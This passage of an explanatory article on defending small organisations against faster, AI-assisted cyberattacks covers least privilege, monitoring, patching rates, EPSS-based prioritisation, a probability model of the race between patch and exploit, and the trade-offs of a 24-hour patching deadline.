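Least privilege starts from the assumption that somebody will get in. The gateway has to check logins and pass traffic to a few servers. It doesn't need to read the company's backups, so an intruder who controls it shouldn't be able to read them either. CISA makes the same point about public-facing devices.

Programs have logins too. A backup program may have a key that never expires and opens every server. The FBI reports that attackers hijack such keys because using them looks like normal activity, and it recommends replacing them with short-lived tokens that each permit one task. If a token expires after an hour, an intruder who finds it in an old file the next day cannot use it.

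Few studies measure how much harm these limits prevent, because good limits keep a break-in small. The best evidence comes from cases and exercises, such as the ARTEX intrusions in which security software stopped the intruders from reaching the central servers.

Detecting an intruder helps only if the response comes in time. CISA tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that is unusual for a particular machine. It also advises organisations to decide in advance who may cut off a system, and to test those steps. The FBI goes further and recommends that software revoke stolen logins and isolate affected machines automatically, with people reviewing the decision afterwards. If a company has nobody on duty at night, only the automatic response the FBI recommends would stop a three-hour attack.

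Automatic responses also affect innocent people. If a program checks 600 logins a day at the small company and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it locks out an employee about three times in a five-day week. Most offices could tolerate that. A waterworks would need more caution before letting software disconnect the computer that controls its pumps.

### Regular tests

The small company's invoice page will never get a public patch, so a penetration test is the most likely way for its owner to learn of the flaw before an attacker does.

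How often the company tests matters because its systems keep changing. If new mistakes appear at random times and the company tests once a year, a mistake goes undetected for six months on average, even if the test catches everything. With weekly tests, the average is three and a half days. The FBI similarly objects that traditional tests happen periodically and measure resistance to attacks at human speed. It recommends automated testing, which is now affordable because companies can use the same AI tools as attackers.

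### How quickly organisations patch

Most organisations fall far short of the Swiss deadline of 24 hours. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled the flaws in KEV, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

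Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with patching data, also published a shorter median of nine days from detection to repair in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while the 43 days run until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere. If a flaw affects 20 laptops, a technician may patch half of them by day nine and the last one on day 43. The longer figure is more relevant to security because an intruder needs only one unpatched machine.

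The same distinction helps explain the 26%. In Abbasi's data, 35% of the machine-level cases were still open after four weeks, and 9% had no prospect of being closed soon. As an invented example, suppose a flaw affects 14 machines and each has a 9% chance of staying unpatched, independently of the others. The chance that all 14 get the patch is then 0.91^14, or about 27%. An organisation can therefore patch nine machines in ten and still leave most flaws open on at least one machine.

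Older data suggest that organisations fix their flaws at a fairly steady rate. The research firm Cyentia found that a typical organisation, large or small, can fix about one in ten of its open flaws in a month. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, also puts the figure at about 10%, while GRC Outlook cites a later analysis that puts it at 15%. At 10% a month, 0.9^12, or 28%, of a set of flaws would still be open after a year. Cyentia's 2019 report *Prioritization to Prediction* gives a close figure of 25%, with a median repair time of 100 days.

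When AI searches increase the number of newly published flaws, a company that fixes a constant share of its open flaws each month ends up with a larger backlog. If 50 new flaws affect the company each month and it fixes 10% of the open ones, the backlog grows until it levels off at 500, where 10% is 50. If the number of new flaws doubles, the backlog eventually doubles, even though the technicians are by then fixing twice as many flaws a month.

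Something like this may already be happening. Abbasi reports that organisations closed more flaws in 2025 than ever before, but that KEV cases on their machines grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The catalogue also grew longer over that time, and Qualys may have scanned more machines, so the threat may not have grown as fast. Abbasi concludes that no amount of extra staff can close the gap and that only automatic repair will. Qualys sells products for automatic repair.

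Cyentia's report gives good reason to doubt that such a fixed limit exists. Organisations patched Microsoft's products 15 times faster than those of Oracle, HP and IBM. They presumably had much the same technicians and approval meetings for all four, so much of the difference must come from how easy Microsoft makes updating. Organisations also closed high-risk flaws almost twice as fast as other flaws, so they can speed up when they know which ones matter.

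### Ranking flaws by the chance of exploitation

A company that can fix only a tenth of its flaws each month has to choose which to fix first. Many start with the most severe, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10 by how bad an attack would be. But attackers may never exploit a severe flaw. According to GRC Outlook, fewer than 10% of published flaws are under attack or have exploit code available. Cyentia found that only 5% of all CVE entries were both present in companies' systems and known to be exploited.

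The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will use a flaw somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. It uses a machine-learning model trained on past attacks. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), the model uses descriptions of the flaw, signs that exploit code exists, and attacks recorded by sensors and decoy systems. The scores change daily.

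Two measures show how well a ranking works. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a company would have fixed by following it, and efficiency is the share of the company's fixes that went to exploited flaws. If attackers use 50 out of 1,000 flaws and a company fixes 100, including 40 of those 50, its coverage is 80% and its efficiency is 40%.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared the third version of EPSS with severity scores:

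| Strategy | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws with a severity of 9.1 or more | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Similar effort, second version of EPSS | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| Similar effort, third version of EPSS | 90.4% | 24.1% |

To fix about 82% of the flaws that attackers exploit, a company would have to fix 58.1% of all published flaws if it ranked them by severity, but only 7.3%, or just under 14,000, if it ranked them by EPSS. No single company has all of those flaws, but the ratio shows how much work a better order can save.

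EPSS has limits that matter more against AI agents. Its scores are based on past attacks, from a time when exploiting a difficult flaw took an expert days. If agents make difficult flaws easy to exploit, flaws with low scores could become dangerous before the scores reflect the change. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS also doesn't account for a company's own protections or the damage an attack would do. The small company's invoice page has no CVE number, so it gets no score.

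In June 2026, CISA (2026) put a simpler kind of ranking into a rule for US federal agencies, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists the four factors that determine the deadline for fixing a flaw: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and some flaws can wait until the next major upgrade.

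For the most urgent cases, CISA's guidance also has a 24-hour deadline, but it runs from when the flaw enters KEV, while the Swiss agency's runs from the release of the patch. If the first attack comes three weeks after the patch, a company that followed the Swiss rule will have been protected for about 20 days. But it will also have rushed to install many patches for flaws that nobody ever attacked.

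### A race between the patch and the attack

Whether 24 hours is fast enough depends on how fast the attackers are. Suppose a patch comes out for a bug in the small company's gateway. Attacks that can use the bug then arrive at random, after m days on average, and the company installs the patch after d days. The chance that an attack comes first is

1 − e^(−d/m)

where e is about 2.718. To see where the formula comes from, divide the d days into n short intervals. The chance of an attack in any one of them is about d/(mn), so the chance of no attack in all of them is (1 − d/(mn))^n. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches e^(−d/m), and the chance of at least one attack is the rest.

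| Patch installed after | Average time until an attack | Chance that the attack comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 95% |
| 1 day | 10 days | about 10% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 63% |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 4% |

If an attacker takes ten days on average, cutting the patching delay from a month to a day greatly reduces a company's chance of being attacked before it patches. If attacks then come ten times faster, a company that patches in a day is more likely than not to be attacked first, so patching alone is no longer enough. To keep that chance at 5%, the company would have to install the patch within about a twentieth of the average time until an attack, which is 12 hours if the average is ten days and little more than an hour if it is one day.

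Even in the favourable case, the risk adds up over a year. If the gateway needs four critical patches and the company takes a day to apply each, the gateway is open to attack for four days in total. With an average of ten days between attacks, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

Nobody has published a reliable value of m for an ordinary company. It falls as the number of attackers rises. For example, if two attackers each take 20 days on average, the first attack will come after an average of ten. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool. Not all of them belong to attackers. The security company Darktrace saw attackers exploit a vulnerable cloud system less than 120 seconds after it went online. Many attackers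 were already looking for that system's flaw, so this single case shows how small m can get but not its usual value.

Real attacks also don't arrive at a constant rate. Right after a patch comes out, there may be no exploit yet, which favours a company that patches within hours. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), British agencies found in 2023 that criminals could usually get an exploit on their forums less than a week after the patch. AI shortens this head start. A company has no head start against a zero-day, and the average time to exploit suggests that such cases matter a lot.

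A patch doesn't remove an intruder who broke in before it was installed and who may have created a new account. In the designated cases, CISA's directive therefore requires agencies to check for an earlier break-in, and its guidance is to save the evidence before patching. If the small company patches late, it should at least look for unfamiliar accounts afterward.

The formula also shows how much a second defence helps. Suppose that such a defence, for example a gateway that accepts connections only from certain addresses, lets only one attack in ten succeed. With a one-day patch and one attempt a day, the chance of a break-in then drops from 63% to about 10%, the same as if the attackers had become ten times slower. The second defence may also stop some zero-day attacks, which a faster patch cannot do.

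AI may speed up both sides equally. If attacks and patches both become ten times faster, d/m and the chance of losing any one race stay the same. But if AI searches also triple the number of flaws found, the company faces three times as many races and so has more chances to lose one. This may partly explain a result cited in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026), in which equal use of AI by attackers and defenders still raised the rate of break-ins.

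The relative speeds also matter in more elaborate models. In a numerical example in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI sped up both attacks and patching, but defenders were then limited by how fast they discovered flaws, and the expected number of exploits grew without bound. Near the tipping point, small changes in speed had large effects. These results come from a model, not from measurements of a real network. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), which simulates a similar problem, calls its results qualitative and says future work needs real company data.

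The arithmetic suggests that the small company should first take offline whatever doesn't need to be online and protect the remaining logins with MFA, because both steps work for as long as they stay in place and don't depend on acting before attackers do. It should then set up automatic patching for whatever outsiders can still reach, followed by access limits and monitoring, starting with the gateway and the administrator accounts. A company that already knows of an unpatched critical flaw in its gateway should fix that before anything else.

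### Objections to the 24-hour rule

Many technicians hesitate to install a patch on the day it is released because it might break something. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. That update added instructions for detecting attacks rather than repairing a flaw, and customers could not delay it. But a faulty patch for a VPN gateway could also lock out a whole company.

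A company can follow the rule and still take precautions. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, so most victims would have been spared if they had been able to delay the update by a few hours. A company with two gateways can update one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. If it has only one, it can first save its settings and make sure it knows how to return to the old version.

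In the patch race, whether a longer wait is worthwhile depends partly on how soon attacks arrive. If they arrive after ten days on average, delaying a patch from the first day to the second raises the chance of being hit first from about 10% to 18%. The delay would be worthwhile only if about one patch in twelve caused as much damage as a break-in and a day's wait revealed the problem. If attacks take a thousand days on average, as they might for an obscure program inside the network, the extra day adds only a tenth of a percentage point, and waiting is sensible.

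Updates can also carry planted code, which is the reason for waiting a few days before installing new packages. In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten recent attacks of this kind and found that in eight, the malicious version had been available for less than a week. Attacks can still be discovered if everybody waits, because security companies check new packages without waiting for customers to install them, as they probably did with the package that Claude Mythos 5 published.

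A waiting period doesn't help against patient attackers. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed updates with a hidden way in. Attackers had been distributing these updates since the spring, but nobody discovered this until December. A company's protection against such an attack depends on the limits it has set on what its software can reach.

Industrial equipment is harder to patch. A waterworks can't restart a pump controller whenever a patch appears, and the controller's maker may have to approve the patch first. On 5 December, ThreatRoundup carried a report of 40 bugs in CODESYS, software for industrial controllers. One of the bugs gives access to the controllers without a login.

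The Swiss deadline applies only to systems reachable from the internet, and a pump controller shouldn't be one of them. Where patching isn't possible, CISA advises removing the system or putting another protection in front of it, such as a filter that lets only a few necessary commands through. Separating the controllers from the office network matters as much, because an intruder who has taken over an office computer could otherwise reach them from there. These measures make a late patch less dangerous, but the flaw remains until the next planned shutdown.

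Small firms may have nobody to install a patch within 24 hours. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes that many of the world's tens of millions of small and medium-sized firms patch late. Cyentia found that smaller firms tend to fix flaws faster than large ones, probably because their systems are simpler, but its data came from customers of a company that sells software for managing flaws. Firms that buy such software have somebody to use it, so the finding and the assumption can both be true.

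For the others, the realistic way to meet the deadline is to let the device update itself. The British NCSC recommends automatic updates for all devices, and patches that need no restart where they exist, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. A firm can also pay a service provider to look after its gateway. Attackers targeted ConnectWise's customers through this kind of outside access, so the firm should limit the provider's access to the gateway. The contract should also specify who installs a critical patch released on a Friday evening.
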